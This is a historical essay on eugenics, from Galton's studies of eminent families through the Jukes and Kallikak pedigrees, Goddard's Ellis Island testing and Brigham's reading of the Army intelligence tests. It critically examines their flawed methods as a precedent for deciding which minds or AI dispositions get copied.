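# The history of eugenics as a precedent for choosing which minds are copied

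## What eugenics proposed and how it bears on copying minds

Eugenics was a programme for improving the inherited qualities of a human population by influencing who had children. The English scientist Francis Galton proposed it in 1865 and named it in 1883. Over the following century, governments in Europe, North America and Asia acted on it through marriage laws, immigration quotas, compulsory sterilization and, in Germany, killing.

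If it became possible to copy some minds a million times and others not at all, someone would have to choose which to copy, or a market or institution would determine the outcome without anyone quite deciding it. Eugenics is the largest past attempt to make a choice of that kind. It was a clumsy attempt because births are slow and every child is a new mixture of two parents.

Choosing which human minds to copy would require brain emulation, a hypothetical computer model of a particular person's brain that would think and act as that person does. The person scanned is the template, and every copy descends from that one scan. No one has emulated a human brain. However, companies that train AI models already choose which dispositions millions of users encounter. An AI disposition is a stable tendency in how a model behaves, such as deference, candour or caution.

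### The argument from eminent families

Breeders had reshaped the bodies of dogs, horses and cattle more or less at will. In *Hereditary Talent and Character*, a two-part magazine article of 1865, Galton set out to show that breeding could control mental qualities equally well. He had no breeding experiment and no worked-out theory of inheritance, so he argued by analogy, admitting "I cannot prove it", and used counting as evidence.

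Galton took a reference book of 605 notable people who lived between 1453 and 1853 and found 102 family relationships among them, about one for every six names. The rate was higher in a directory of living celebrities, where 25 of the 85 men listed under the letter A had relatives elsewhere in the book. Of 39 Lord Chancellors, who held the highest legal office in England, 13 had highly eminent kinsmen. Galton estimated that a Lord Chancellor's son who went into the law was more than a thousand times more likely to reach the same office than the son of equally rich but undistinguished parents.

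Galton himself raised the obvious objection that a great man's son gets a better start. He conceded that birth counted for a good deal in politics and the army, so he repeated the count using only the 330 names from science and literature, and still found 51 with distinguished relations. He wrote that there was "no favour here beyond the advantage of a good education". But few boys in his country got a good education, so this exception covered most of the help a family could give.

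Four years later Galton repeated the exercise at book length in *Hereditary Genius*. His main sample was the 286 judges who had sat in England between 1660 and 1865, of whom 109 had one or more eminent relations. His argument depends on a premise he stated at the outset, that high reputation is "a pretty accurate test of high ability". He compared public life to a long examination marked by the world. When he found that 80 per cent of the Lord Chancellors had eminent relations, against 36 per cent of the other judges, he took this as a sign that abler men have abler kin. Some readers suspected that Lord Chancellors found jobs for their relatives. Galton referred them back to his premise about reputation and added a list of the most impressive families, but this doesn't answer the objection, because favouritism would produce the same list.

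Galton also tested whether ability was distributed at random. If it were, families with several eminent members would be extremely rare. He found 39 cases of a single eminent relation and 15 of four or more. This rules out luck, but it does not separate inheritance from money, schooling and patronage, which also run in families. Galton could say little about mothers, because the biographers he relied on had hardly recorded them.

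The Spectator's 1869 review, *Hereditary Genius*, argued that even if some mental characteristics pass from parent to child, genius is plainly not one of them, since nobody expects Shelley's son to be another Shelley. The statistician Karl Pearson admired Galton and supported eugenics, but in *Life of Francis Galton* he judged whole columns of the kinship tables incorrect. Galton's figure of 48 eminent sons for every 100 eminent fathers assumed that each father had only one son. With two or two and a half sons each, the figure drops to between 19 and 24. Pearson still thought this was far too high, and his own calculation gave 13. Eminence did cluster in families, but much less than Galton claimed, and his method could not distinguish between the reasons for it.

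### From a family pattern to a programme

In the second half of his 1865 article, Galton suggested dividing the rising generation into two castes that would not intermarry, with A selected for natural gifts and B made up of "the refuse". He assumed that the castes started equal in number, and that A couples raised slightly more than two and a half children each and B couples slightly fewer than one and a half. If the exact values are 8/3 and 4/3, which fits his results, B shrinks from half the population to a third after one generation, a fifth after two and a ninth after three. Galton thought B would disappear without force if people came to frown on marriages between A and B as they frowned on marriages between cousins, and if A married early and B late.

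The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the children of A are themselves A. Galton's own count casts doubt on this, since only eight in every hundred sons of distinguished men rivalled their fathers. He blamed the mothers, whom those men had chosen more or less at random, and expected the rate to rise once talented people married each other. He may have been partly right, but he had no data on it.

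The scheme has two parts, which later eugenicists named positive and negative eugenics. Positive eugenics means encouraging people judged superior to have more children. Galton's version was a half-joking fantasy in which the state examines all its young men and women, matches the top ten of each, gives every couple £5,000 and pays for their children's upbringing. Negative eugenics means preventing people judged inferior from having children. Galton's early suggestions for this were also mild, at least in tone. He wrote that in the best form of civilization, the weak would find a refuge in celibate monasteries and sisterhoods.

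A fear that the wrong people were having children lay behind both levers. Galton at first counted many pampered heirs of the wealthy among the unfit, but he later came to mean the poor. In 1865 he complained that civilization "preserves weakly lives", and he directed much of his scorn at the rich, whose money he said kept their sickly children alive while sturdier poor children died. In 1869 he wrote that the able were marrying late or moving to unhealthy cities, and that "the improvident and unambitious are those who chiefly keep up the breed". By 1904 he was worrying about falling fertility in the upper classes.

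Eugenics included ideas about race from the beginning. In his 1865 article, Galton assigned fixed characters to American Indians and West Africans based on travellers' reports, and wrote of feeble nations giving way before nobler ones. In 1883 he coined the word "eugenics" from a Greek term for people of good stock, and defined it to cover any influence that helped the more suitable races or strains of blood to prevail over the less suitable.

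Galton presented his mature version of eugenics in a lecture to London's Sociological Society, with Pearson in the chair. *Eugenics* (Galton, 1904) defined the subject as the science of all influences that improve the inborn qualities of a race or develop them to the best advantage. To defend the word "improve", Galton set aside moral character, which he said raised "almost hopeless difficulties", and told a fable about zoo animals. The animals could never agree on an absolute morality, because the hunters and the hunted had such different ideals, but they would all agree that it is better to be healthy than sick and vigorous than weak. He wanted eugenics to aim only for good specimens of each kind, with health, energy, ability, manliness and a courteous disposition. He did not want everyone to be alike, and thought a society made up entirely of men like Marcus Aurelius would be very dull.

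This position is more careful than people usually give Galton credit for, but he did not keep to it over the next two pages. He wrote that the community could be trusted to exclude criminals and "others whom it rates as undesirable", and that the aim was for the "useful classes" to contribute more than their share to the next generation. He did not say what these classes were useful for, or who would judge. He did warn that hasty action would discredit the science, and he wanted long study first. Five years later, in the preface to a collection of his essays, he still thought a great deal of investigation was necessary, but held that enough was known to justify "large efforts to instruct the public".

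### The genetics

Galton developed all this without knowing what a gene was. Gregor Mendel's experiments on peas went almost unread until 1900, and *Hereditary Genius* relied instead on Darwin's guess about particles circulating in the blood. Readers need only a few ideas from genetics, which replaced that guess, to judge the programmes that followed.

A gene is a stretch of DNA that parents pass to their children and that affects how the body develops or works. Genes come in variants, and a person has two copies of most genes, one from each parent. A recessive gene is a variant that has a visible effect only in someone who inherits it from both parents. A person with one copy is a carrier and does not show the effect. Cystic fibrosis, a serious disease of the lungs and digestion, is inherited this way. If two carriers have a child, the child has a one in four chance of having the disease,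 a one in two chance of being a carrier, and a one in four chance of inheriting no copy. Most affected children therefore have healthy parents, so sterilizing affected people removes little of a recessive gene from a population.

Most of the qualities Galton cared about do not follow such a simple pattern. Height, for example, is a polygenic trait, meaning that very many genes each influence it by a small amount. Upbringing and circumstance also affect it. Researchers predict such a trait by adding up the estimated effects of a person's genetic variants, and the result is called a polygenic score.

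Heritability is the most troublesome term. It is the share of the variation in a trait that is associated with genetic differences in one population and one environment. It does not measure how far the trait can change. If every child in a country got the same food and schooling, the heritability of height and test scores would rise without any change in their genes, because differences in environment would cause less of the variation.

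Height shows that a highly heritable trait is not necessarily fixed. In well-fed populations, most of the variation in height is associated with genetic differences, yet average heights rose over the nineteenth and twentieth centuries much faster than genes could have changed. As a Cambridge undergraduate in the early 1840s, Galton was just under five feet ten and taller than most of the crowd. When he returned some forty years later, he was clearly shorter than the average student. He may have shrunk a little with age, but he attributed much of the improvement among the better-off to food, warmer clothes and airier bedrooms, and he was very likely right.

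Galton also found that the offspring of extreme parents tend to be less extreme than the parents, a pattern now known as regression toward the mean. Selection on a heritable trait can still work. Tall parents have children who are on average taller than the population, though shorter than the parents, and breeders have always relied on that smaller gain. *The Origins of Eugenics*, a school text from Facing History & Ourselves, therefore goes too far when it infers that regression, if it held for people, would make improvement by selection impossible. The breeders' success does not show, however, that selection worked on the traits eugenicists chose, at the speed they promised.

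### Four questions to put to each programme

The programmes that grew out of Galton's proposal differed greatly from one another, and copying minds would differ from all of them. Asking the same four questions about each makes it possible to compare them.

A selection criterion is the trait or measurement used to choose who propagates and who does not. It can fail by measuring the desired trait poorly. Galton, for example, judged talent by reputation, which also reflects family connections. A criterion can also fail by accurately measuring something that nobody should have wanted more of.

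A programme can aim at a trait worth having and still get the science wrong, either about how the trait is inherited or about how quickly selection can change it.

Galton relied mostly on money, honours and disapproval, but his successors soon turned to coercion. With emulations, the people at risk of coercion would include those who are copied as well as those left out, since someone might copy a person without their consent.

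Political capture occurs when those who fund or run a selection programme turn it to their own interests or prejudices. The best illustration in Galton's early work is a passage about dogs. Galton observed that breeders had produced dogs that point, retrieve, fondle and bite, but as far as he knew no one had ever bred dogs for general intelligence, because very clever dogs are "of little value as slaves". They go off on their own errands, steal, bear grudges, and show contempt for a sportsman who misses his shot. Galton thought it would make an interesting hobby for some country philosopher to collect the cleverest dogs he could hear of and breed from them for intellect alone, which breeders had no reason to do.

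## Poverty, vice and "feeblemindedness" as hereditary categories, 1877–1914

Galton had looked for evidence of heredity among judges and men of science, while American investigators looked for it in jails and poorhouses. The first well-known American study did not conclude that heredity was the main cause of crime and poverty.

In *The Jukes* (1877), Richard Dugdale described a family he had come across while inspecting thirteen county jails for the New York Prison Association. Six prisoners in one jail, with four surnames among them, turned out to be related. By his count, 17 of their 29 closest male relatives were criminals. He traced the family back to five women born in the mid-eighteenth century, probably not all full sisters, and gathered facts about 709 people, 169 of whom belonged only by marriage or cohabitation. "Jukes" was a pseudonym that covered 42 surnames. Dugdale accepted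 only official records as evidence of crime and poor relief, but he relied on relatives, employers and old residents for family history.

Dugdale noticed that the female descendants of a chaste sister were more often chaste than those of an unchaste one, but he warned that a table showing this could lead people to mistake a coincidence for a correlation. He then examined individual lives, including that of a girl who was arrested for vagrancy with her sister in her mid-teens. She married a hard-working cement burner and became a respectable wife and mother, while her two sisters, who had the same parents and much the same upbringing, became prostitutes. Dugdale concluded that environment was "the ultimate controlling factor in determining careers". He recommended kindergarten-style teaching, training in a trade, and moving the children of habitual criminals into good families.

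Dugdale thought heredity counted for more than environment in idiocy and insanity. He also thought habits could become hereditary if conditions stayed the same for long enough, an idea most biologists later abandoned. He estimated that the Jukes had cost the public $1,308,000 over 75 years, a figure that was easy to remember and to misuse. It covered 1,200 supposed members of the family, many of whom he had never traced. The largest item, $600,000, was the lost wages of 400 men, based on his assumption that 40 diseased women had each infected ten men.

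In 1910 the sociologist Franklin Giddings, introducing a new edition of Dugdale, told readers that the book did not prove criminality and pauperism were hereditary, although most people thought it did. The correction had little effect. Arthur Estabrook restudied the family for the Eugenics Record Office, the main American centre for eugenic research, and published the results in 1916. According to *At a Glance* (2024), he made feeblemindedness one of the family's chief hereditary features and treated crime as a consequence of it. Dugdale had paid little attention to mental disability and had associated crime with an excess of physical vigour. Davenport (1916), in *Preface To The Jukes*, wrote that the family's founders had drifted to the frontier because their "constitution did not fit them for participation in a highly organized society". On this view, the huts and neglected children that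 Dugdale had treated as causes were effects of the family's constitution.

### Making a pedigree

The biologist Charles Davenport opened the Eugenics Record Office in 1910 at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, with money from the Harriman railroad fortune. He wanted to know which human traits followed Mendel's rules. He could not run breeding experiments on people, so he sent out field workers to collect family histories.

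Most of the field workers were college-educated women, and their training was short. At the Training School for feebleminded children in Vineland, New Jersey, which used a similar method, field workers there prepared through "weeks of residence", according to Goddard's *The Kallikak Family* (1912). They observed the pupils and learned how the staff tested them, then went out to judge whole families.

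The "feeblemindedness" that investigators were supposed to recognize was hard to define. The term covered intellectual disability, but also poverty and conduct the investigators disapproved of. *Feeble-mindedness* (1915), a review by the editor of the Journal of Heredity, cited a definition under which mental defect left people unable to perform their duties "in the position of life to which" they were born. Under that definition, a lawyer's son who could manage only a labourer's job might be defective, even though a labourer's son with the same abilities would not be.

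Many of the people in a pedigree were dead, so the field workers judged them by reputation. Goddard compared this to judging the character of Washington or Lincoln, though he admitted that defective people left few documents. A missing marriage record could count as evidence. Goddard wrote that experienced workers became expert at inferring the condition of people they had never seen, by noticing when neighbours described those people in the same words they used for people the workers had seen.

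Allen (2011), in *Eugenics and Modern Biology*, cites the Eugenics Record Office's study of the Dacks, a family of Irish descent in Pennsylvania. The field worker Anna Wendt Finlayson described William Dack, who had died almost fifty years earlier, as a "peculiar, silly old fellow" who drank and stole sheep. Her evidence that he had married his first cousin came from an interview with a woman who had heard it from an old resident, since dead. Finlayson did meet James Dack, known locally as "Rotten Jimmy" because of the ulcers on his legs, and reported that his conversation soon revealed a childlike mind.

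Eugenicists then began to treat these descriptions as hereditary traits. Davenport took "shiftlessness" as an important element in poverty, sorted the members of two families by how shiftless they were, and compared parents with children. Someone out of work for lack of jobs could therefore be recorded as having an inherited defect. Family charts marked pauperism and drunkenness with symbols, just as they marked eye colour or an extra finger, so all of these looked like the same kind of trait.

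Finally, the researchers checked the chart for Mendelian ratios. If a single recessive gene caused feeblemindedness, two affected parents would have only affected children, and an affected parent and a carrier would have affected children about half the time. Because carriers appear normal, the theory could fit almost any family. If two apparently normal parents had a feebleminded child, Allen explains, the researchers assumed that both were carriers and then searched the family's past for feebleminded ancestors, often reading the condition into whatever descriptions they could find. Finding such an ancestor seemed to confirm that the parents were carriers.

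The method rested on the unit-character error, the belief that each trait corresponds to a single gene. Some traits in peas behave roughly that way, but traits shaped by many genes, such as height, do not. In the 1920s the zoologist Herbert Jennings complained that knowledgeable geneticists had dropped the idea ten to fifteen years earlier, about when the Eugenics Record Office was starting work. Feeblemindedness was not a single trait, either. In 1914 the British writer K. L. Kenrick called the label so vague and subjective as to be meaningless.

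In 1919 Davenport extended this reasoning to love of the sea, which he called thalassophilia. He claimed it was a sex-linked recessive trait that ran in the families of naval officers. Such traits appear mostly in men because the gene sits on the X chromosome, and men have only one X chromosome, so a single copy of the gene is enough to produce the trait. But naval officers were all men because navies did not commission women. The theory also fits badly with the familiar case of an officer whose son follows him to sea, since a son gets his X chromosome from his mother and could not have inherited the gene from his father.

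In 1916 Davenport published pedigrees to show an inherited factor in pellagra, a disease that damages the skin, the digestion and the mind. Pellagra is caused by a lack of niacin in the diet, and it was common among poor Southerners who lived largely on maize. It ran in families because their members ate the same food. Joseph Goldberger of the US Public Health Service had already induced pellagra in prison volunteers by restricting their diet. People who followed Davenport on pellagra would have spent their time looking for hereditary defects when the patients needed better food.

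### The Kallikaks

*The Kallikak Family* seemed to offer what *The Jukes* had lacked, a comparison between two lines of descent from one man. *Who Was Deborah Kallikak?* (Smith and Wehmeyer, 2012) ranks the two books among the most visible eugenic family narratives of the early twentieth century. Henry Goddard, the psychologist who ran the laboratory at Vineland, began with a pupil he called Deborah, who had arrived there in 1897 at age eight. She had been born in an almshouse, neither of her mother's two husbands would support her, and she was doing badly at school.

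By age twenty-two, Deborah could read cornet music, make furniture, embroider dresses and run an electric sewing machine, and she sometimes took charge of a group at the school. But she spelled badly, struggled with arithmetic that did not involve familiar objects, and scored at the level of a nine-year-old on a mental test. Goddard attributed her condition to heredity and predicted that she would fall into vice and crime if she left the school.

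Goddard's field worker, Elizabeth Kite, traced the relatives and kept finding a respectable family of the same name. Goddard came to suspect that Deborah's branch was a degenerate offshoot of that family, but for months he could not find the connection. Then a granddaughter, gossiping about the family, let slip that her grandfather, Martin, was illegitimate. Goddard built a story on this remark and said he had verified it. In the story, a young soldier, Martin Kallikak senior, met a feebleminded girl in a tavern at the start of the American Revolution, fathered Martin junior, and later married a respectable woman. Goddard counted 496 descendants of the marriage, all normal, and 480 descendants of the tavern girl, of whom 143 were feebleminded and 46 normal.

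Goddard could not classify the other 291 people, three-fifths of the tavern girl's line, and later accounts soon left them out. *The Rights of Babes to Be Well Born*, an article in a medical journal, treated the figures as conclusive proof and said that only 46 of the 480 were apparently normal. Goddard's totals for a wider group of 1,146 relatives do not add up, since his three categories account for only 1,040 of them.

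A worse problem with the comparison is that the two lines differed in almost everything besides descent. One married into leading families, while the other was often poor. In the tavern girl's line 82 people died in infancy, against 15 in the other, as one would expect from poverty. The book also contains hints that upbringing mattered. Goddard wrote that Mendel's rule required all fifteen children of one feebleminded couple to be feebleminded, and he admitted one exception, a daughter. But his account includes a second daughter who never showed signs of the condition. Both had grown up in good families that took them in. So had Sylvia and Amy, two daughters of Martin junior whom Goddard classed as normal. Placement did not always work. One of Deborah's half-sisters passed through thirteen families in five years, though a child who moves that often has hardly had a new upbringing.

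Goddard's contrast between good and bad blood is too sharp even on his own assumptions. If Martin junior was feebleminded because of a recessive gene, his respectable father was a carrier, and about half of the father's legitimate children should also have been carriers.

Goddard partly recognized that the book went too far. In the preface he admitted that he had made "rather dogmatic statements" for the benefit of lay readers, and that the book's data did not establish that Mendel's law applied to human heredity. He asked scientists to wait for a larger book.

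Later research undermined the story. Deborah's real name was Emma Wolverton. The genealogists David MacDonald and Nancy McAdams reported in 2001 that the man Goddard called Martin junior was John Wolverton, the son of Gabriel Wolverton and his wife Catherine, and not the illegitimate son of a tavern girl. Goodspeed Histories, a local history site, gives the same line of descent. John Wolverton was prosperous enough to buy two tracts of land for cash in 1809, and in 1850 every adult in his household could read. His descendants included poor farmers, but also schoolteachers and a bank treasurer. Emma Wolverton spent the rest of her life in institutions and died in 1978. People who have since looked into her life have concluded that she did not have an intellectual disability by today's standards.

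### Moral imbeciles in British law

Britain gave such categories legal force in the Mental Deficiency Act of 1913, passed the year after Goddard's book appeared. The Act allowed authorities to place people in institutions or under guardianship if they belonged to one of four classes: idiots, imbeciles, feebleminded persons and moral imbeciles. It defined a moral imbecile as someone who from an early age showed a permanent mental defect together with "strong vicious or criminal propensities" that punishment had done little or nothing to deter.

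The definition formally required a mental defect as well as bad behaviour, but the Act provided no independent test for the defect, and a doctor could easily infer it from the behaviour. A person who kept stealing after several punishments had met the behavioural requirement, and the same conduct went a good way towards persuading a doctor that they had a mental defect.

The authorities also needed grounds to intervene, such as neglect, a criminal conviction or habitual drunkenness. One ground applied only to women. The authorities could act if a woman judged defective was receiving poor relief while pregnant with an illegitimate child or when she gave birth to one. An unmarried mother whose parents could afford to keep her did not fall under this clause, whatever her intelligence.

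The Act did not authorize sterilization, and officials did not have to show that a defect was hereditary. But confinement in institutions that separated men from women prevented people from having children, and many eugenicists supported the Act for that reason.

### Heron's critique and its failure

David Heron, himself a eugenicist, wrote the most detailed early attack on the American pedigrees. He worked under Karl Pearson at the Galton Laboratory in London and feared that careless research would discredit the cause. In a 62-page pamphlet of 1913, he warned that recent American studies threatened to put eugenics "entirely outside the pale of true science".

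The Legacies of Eugenics project's *Heron (1913) Mendelism and the Problem of Mental Defect* summarizes Heron's case against the American research. The Eugenics Record Office had told its field workers to "make a special search" for the relatives that Mendelian theory required. Its published tables contradicted one another, listing people who had "died early" as also married with twelve children. Davenport counted alcoholism as normal, as a hidden defect or as an open one, whichever fit his theory. According to Allen, Heron also objected that the Americans had assumed the genetic make-up of many ancestors without evidence.

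His best argument concerned the one prediction whose failure hidden carriers could not explain. If feeblemindedness was a simple recessive trait, two feebleminded parents could never have a normal child. In the Office's own records, 10 of 112 such cases broke the rule in one set and 15 of 22 in another. It was quite possible that some of the parents had been misdiagnosed, or that the mother's husband was not the father. Either error could explain an exception, but a study without reliable diagnoses and paternity could not establish a Mendelian ratio.

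A companion pamphlet of 1914, Pearson and Jaederhølm's *Mendelism and the Problem of Mental Defect*, used mental measurements to argue against a sharp division between defective and normal minds, according to the Legacies of Eugenics project. If ability varies continuously, someone has to decide where to draw the line between the two, and the inheritance of a gene cannot depend on where an official draws it.

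The Office did not change its methods. Estabrook's restudy of the Jukes, Finlayson's account of the Dacks and Davenport's pellagra pedigrees all came out in 1916. Spencer and Paul (1998), in *The failure of a scientific critique*, point out that Heron and Pearson had identified most of the Office's errors at the time, and so reject the explanation that these came to light only when genetics advanced. They argue that even correct criticism needs certain social conditions to be effective.

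Heron was in a weak position in 1913. Pearson's laboratory had been fighting the Mendelians for years over heredity in general, and the Mendelians were largely winning. American geneticists could probably dismiss the pamphlet as part of that dispute, even though most of its points would have held whichever side was right about heredity. Davenport also had his own institute, staff and publications, and did not need London's approval.

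Heron's corrections also offered little to anyone who wanted to protect the people in the pedigrees, since a legislator could accept them all and still want to lock up the feebleminded. He criticized the American advice that "weakness should marry strength" because it would produce normal-looking carriers and hide the defect for generations.

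## Intelligence tests as instruments of classification, 1905–1930

The field workers who compiled the American pedigrees judged strangers by gossip and appearance, so Heron had reason to ask how they knew who was feebleminded. A test with fixed questions and a numerical score seemed to solve this problem. In Paris, the psychologist Alfred Binet and his colleague Théodore Simon had already built one to help schools decide which children belonged in special classes.

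### Binet's scale

Binet described a series of short tests in *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* (1905), ranging from very easy to about the level of an average child. In the first, the examiner moved a lighted match and watched whether the child's eyes followed it. In the fourth, the examiner showed the child a piece of chocolate and a block of wood of the same size, and the child passed by putting only the chocolate in their mouth. The examination took at most twenty minutes. Binet cared more about judgement than memory, and he worded some questions to invite absurd answers.

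In 1908 Binet and Simon regrouped the tests by age, which let them state a result as a mental age. According to *Debunking Intelligence Experts* (1922), by the American journalist Walter Lippmann, a test became a seven-year test if about 65 per cent of the seven-year-olds in a sample of Paris schoolchildren could pass it. A child who passed all the seven-year tests and none of the eight-year tests had a mental age of seven, whatever the child's real age. The pass rate was a convention, and with a stricter one Binet would have found more backward children in the same classrooms. The psychologist Lewis Terman later revised the scale at Stanford University and reported results as an intelligence quotient, or IQ, which is mental age divided by actual age and multiplied by 100. A five-year-old with a mental age of four has an IQ of 80.

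Binet wrote that his scale did not strictly measure intelligence, because minds cannot be laid side by side as lengths can. It ranked children, which was good enough for practical purposes. He wanted to know a child's condition on the day of the examination "and that only", and he declined to say what had caused a child's backwardness or whether it would last. However, he also believed that he had separated natural intelligence from schooling, since he gave children nothing to read or write, and later testers made the same claim with much less caution.

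By 1909 Binet was openly disputing the view that intelligence is a fixed quantity. Today in Science History quotes his protest against the "brutal pessimism" of philosophers who held it. The Hechinger Report's *Even the father of IQ tests* quotes his complaint from the same year that teachers lost interest in pupils of low intelligence. He died in 1911, before American psychologists had made much use of his scale.

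### Goddard and the "moron"

Henry Goddard came across the tests in 1908 while looking in Europe for methods to use in his laboratory at Vineland. He translated them and distributed thousands of copies. Elizabeth Kite, who traced the Kallikak family for him, later translated Binet's 1905 paper, so by 1916 Goddard's own institution had published Binet's warnings in English.

In 1910 Goddard proposed the new word "moron", from the Greek for foolish, for adults with a mental age between eight and twelve. Binet had designed his scale for children who were struggling at school, but Goddard's new class included adults who worked, married and seemed ordinary to their neighbours. *The Kallikaks of Kansas*, a tract that borrowed the name of the family Goddard had studied, called morons and borderline cases "the most dangerous of all" because other people were unlikely to recognize them. On this view,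 a low score counted against adults even if they coped with daily life.

Goddard also believed that low scores were inherited. In *Wanted*, Goddard (1911) warned people who placed children for adoption that mental deficiency passed from parents to children and grandchildren. He described a bright, attractive girl in whom no expert could find anything wrong, but whose mother was plainly feebleminded. Binet used mental age to record how a child had done compared with other children, whereas Goddard treated it as a measure of a single inherited trait and worried about a person's heredity even when they performed well.

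### Ellis Island

In 1913 Goddard sent assistants to Ellis Island, the immigration station in New York harbour, to test whether they could pick out feebleminded immigrants by sight and whether mental tests would work on new arrivals. According to WGBH's *It Took a Eugenicist to Come Up With Moron* (2014), he chose women because he thought they were more intuitive.

Palij (2007) reproduces Goddard's description of how his team chose its subjects. One assistant picked out 39 Italians and Russians who looked feebleminded to her, and another tested them. For the part of the study that became famous, the assistants chose 35 Jews, 22 Hungarians, 50 Italians and 45 Russians who seemed representative of their groups. Government doctors had already removed anyone they recognized as defective, and the assistants passed over anyone who was obviously intelligent. All the subjects had travelled in steerage,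 the cheapest class. Mullan (1917) explains in *Mental Examination of Immigrants* that only passengers without cabins had to go to Ellis Island for examination.

The ordinary scoring classed 83 per cent of the Jews, 80 per cent of the Hungarians, 79 per cent of the Italians and 87 per cent of the Russians as feebleminded. Goddard found this hard to believe. He built an easier scale from the questions that three-quarters of the immigrants had passed, and about 40 per cent still failed. The Survey's *Two Immigrants Out Of Five Feebleminded* (1917) quotes him: "it is never wise to discard a scientific result because of apparent absurdity". He even suspected that the new scale was too lenient. It left out a question asking for definitions of common objects, to which 60 per cent of the group had replied that a table is to eat on or a horse is to ride.

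These numbers can't support a rate for any nationality. With only 22 Hungarians, one person changes the result by four or five percentage points. The assistants chose their subjects by eye from the middle of a line, after doctors had already removed some people from it. They worked mostly through interpreters, whose choice of words could make a question harder or easier. The test also classified too many adults of any origin as feebleminded. Snyderman and Herrnstein (1983), in *Intelligence Tests and the Immigration Act of 1924*, cite Terman's estimate that about half the adults who scored low but normal on his own scale would have counted as feebleminded on Goddard's.

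In the summary of *Mental Tests and the Immigrant*, Goddard (1917) wrote that the study did not determine the percentage of feebleminded people even in the groups he tested. He also thought that poverty explained the low scores better than heredity did, partly because twenty years of similar immigration had not noticeably increased feeblemindedness among people of foreign descent. Some later critics left this out and reported the percentages as his conclusions about whole peoples. But Goddard had invited the misreading by also writing that the figures would need only a small reduction to apply to steerage passengers generally.

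The study probably did harm well before he published it. The Survey reported that the study had helped persuade the doctors at Ellis Island that many immigrants were of low intelligence. Deportations for feeblemindedness were about 350 per cent above the level of the previous five years in 1913, and about 570 per cent above it in 1914. Other pressures may account for some of that rise. The people deported had no way to challenge a mental age they had been assigned.

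### The Army tests and Brigham's reading of them

When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, a committee of psychologists under Robert Yerkes offered to sort recruits by mental ability. By the end of 1918, examiners had tested about 1.7 million men. Those who could read English took a written test called Alpha, and those who could not took Beta, which used pictures.

Both tests drew on everyday American life. One Alpha question asked whether Crisco, a brand of cooking fat, was a medicine, a disinfectant, a toothpaste or a food. In one Beta item, recruits had to draw the net missing from a picture of a tennis court. A clever farmhand from Sicily might never have seen a tennis court. Many native-born men struggled too. Snyderman and Herrnstein cite a 1923 critic who reported that the most common score was zero on six of Alpha's eight parts. A test on which many people score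 zero cannot measure differences in ability among them.

The psychologists converted the scores into mental ages and arrived at an average of 13.08 years for white draftees, barely above Goddard's upper limit for a moron. They also found that immigrants who had lived longer in America scored higher, and that those who had been there for more than twenty years did as well as the native-born. Yerkes and his colleagues left open whether the higher scores reflected greater intelligence or a fault in the method.

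In *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923), the Princeton psychologist Carl Brigham argued that the tests measured inborn ability, so the lower scores of recent arrivals had to mean that worse stock was arriving. He blamed the shift in immigration from northern Europe to southern and eastern Europe. He rejected the explanation that immigrants who had lived in the country longer scored higher because they had learned English and American ways. If that were the reason, he wrote, scores should have risen with length of residence only on Alpha, which required English, but they had risen equally on Alpha and Beta.

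Brigham's argument depended on Beta being free of American culture, and the Army's own testers had pointed out that it was not. His data also came from a single point in time. Separating the effect of living in America from a change in who was immigrating would have required testing the same immigrants on arrival and again years later. The ages of the men make his explanation still less likely. Most draftees were in their twenties, so a man with more than twenty years in the country had usually arrived as a small child and gone to American schools.

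Several psychologists objected immediately. E. G. Boring, who had worked on the Army tests, listed five other explanations and thought Brigham was probably wrong. William Bagley, a professor of education, pointed out that draftees from states with better schools scored higher. This doesn't prove that better schools raise scores, since able populations may also build better schools, but Brigham couldn't rule out that they do.

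### Lippmann against Terman

The most public argument began the year before Brigham's book, when popular writers started telling Americans that their average mental age was about fourteen. Lippmann replied in six New Republic articles that the average adult cannot have less than average adult intelligence, any more than the average mile can be three-quarters of a mile long. If 1.7 million soldiers scored below Terman's standard for an adult, he argued, the mistake was more likely in the standard, which rested on a few hundred Californians.

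Terman (1922), in *The Great Conspiracy*, answered Lippmann with heavy sarcasm and some good evidence. Psychologists had given the Army tests to large groups of schoolchildren, and on every test the average draftee scored below the average fourteen-year-old. This comparison did not depend on Terman's Californian sample. Terman admitted, however, that one could rename his fourteen-year tests "Average Adult", which was roughly what Lippmann had argued.

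Lippmann had also argued that the Army could have doubled its number of top men by allowing more time. The Army could certainly have moved the threshold, but the time limit did not determine how the men ranked. When 510 men took the test with normal and then double time, their two sets of scores correlated at .965, where 1 is a perfect correlation. When Lippmann compared testing to tossing coins, Terman replied that children tested twice, sometimes years apart, usually produced correlations above .80. Arnold-Forster, in *Democracy and Expertise in the Lippmann-Terman Controversy*, adds that Lippmann was wrong to think the Army results had refuted Terman's scale, since the Army psychologists had drawn heavily on that scale.

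The role of heredity was harder to settle. Terman had found that the correlation between IQ and social class fell as children grew older, from .43 among the youngest to .29 among twelve- to fourteen-year-olds. He took this as evidence for heredity, because he expected the effects of a good or bad home to build up with time. Lippmann replied that home makes up almost all of a small child's world but much less of a schoolchild's. He added that Terman had tested no children under four, and so could not know what the first years of life contributed.

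Terman made fun of this by proposing a bureau to study the effects of baby talk and safety pins on IQ. He also asked why children from the same nursery often had very different scores, and why identical twins were more alike than fraternal ones. The twin comparison was his best point, and later twin studies have supported it. Few researchers now doubt that genes account for a good part of the differences in scores within a population. Genetic differences within a population do not explain why the averages of two populations differ when one has had better schools.

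In the same reply, Terman conceded that the tests measured "native ability plus other things" and that nobody yet knew how much the other things mattered. Lippmann agreed that the tests sorted pupils better than ordinary school examinations did. Their stated views of the tests were not far apart. But earlier in 1922 Terman had called recent immigrants from southern and southeastern Europe "distinctly inferior mentally" and had recommended a minimum mental standard for all immigrants, before he knew how much the scores reflected things other than native ability.

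### Retractions and rising scores

Goddard publicly changed his mind in 1928, saying that he had gone over to the enemy. He now held that most people with a mental age of twelve were not feebleminded, that education could make many morons capable of managing their own affairs, and that they generally did not need to live in institutions.

In 1930 Brigham, too, retracted his conclusions. He had come to see that the Alpha and Beta tests measured different mixtures of abilities, so their parts could not be added up into a single measure of intelligence. He also concluded that a test in English could not fairly compare people who had grown up speaking other languages. He called his own book one of the most pretentious studies of its kind and said it was without foundation. The immigration quotas of 1924 were already law by then. Historians dispute whether the tests had influenced Congress.

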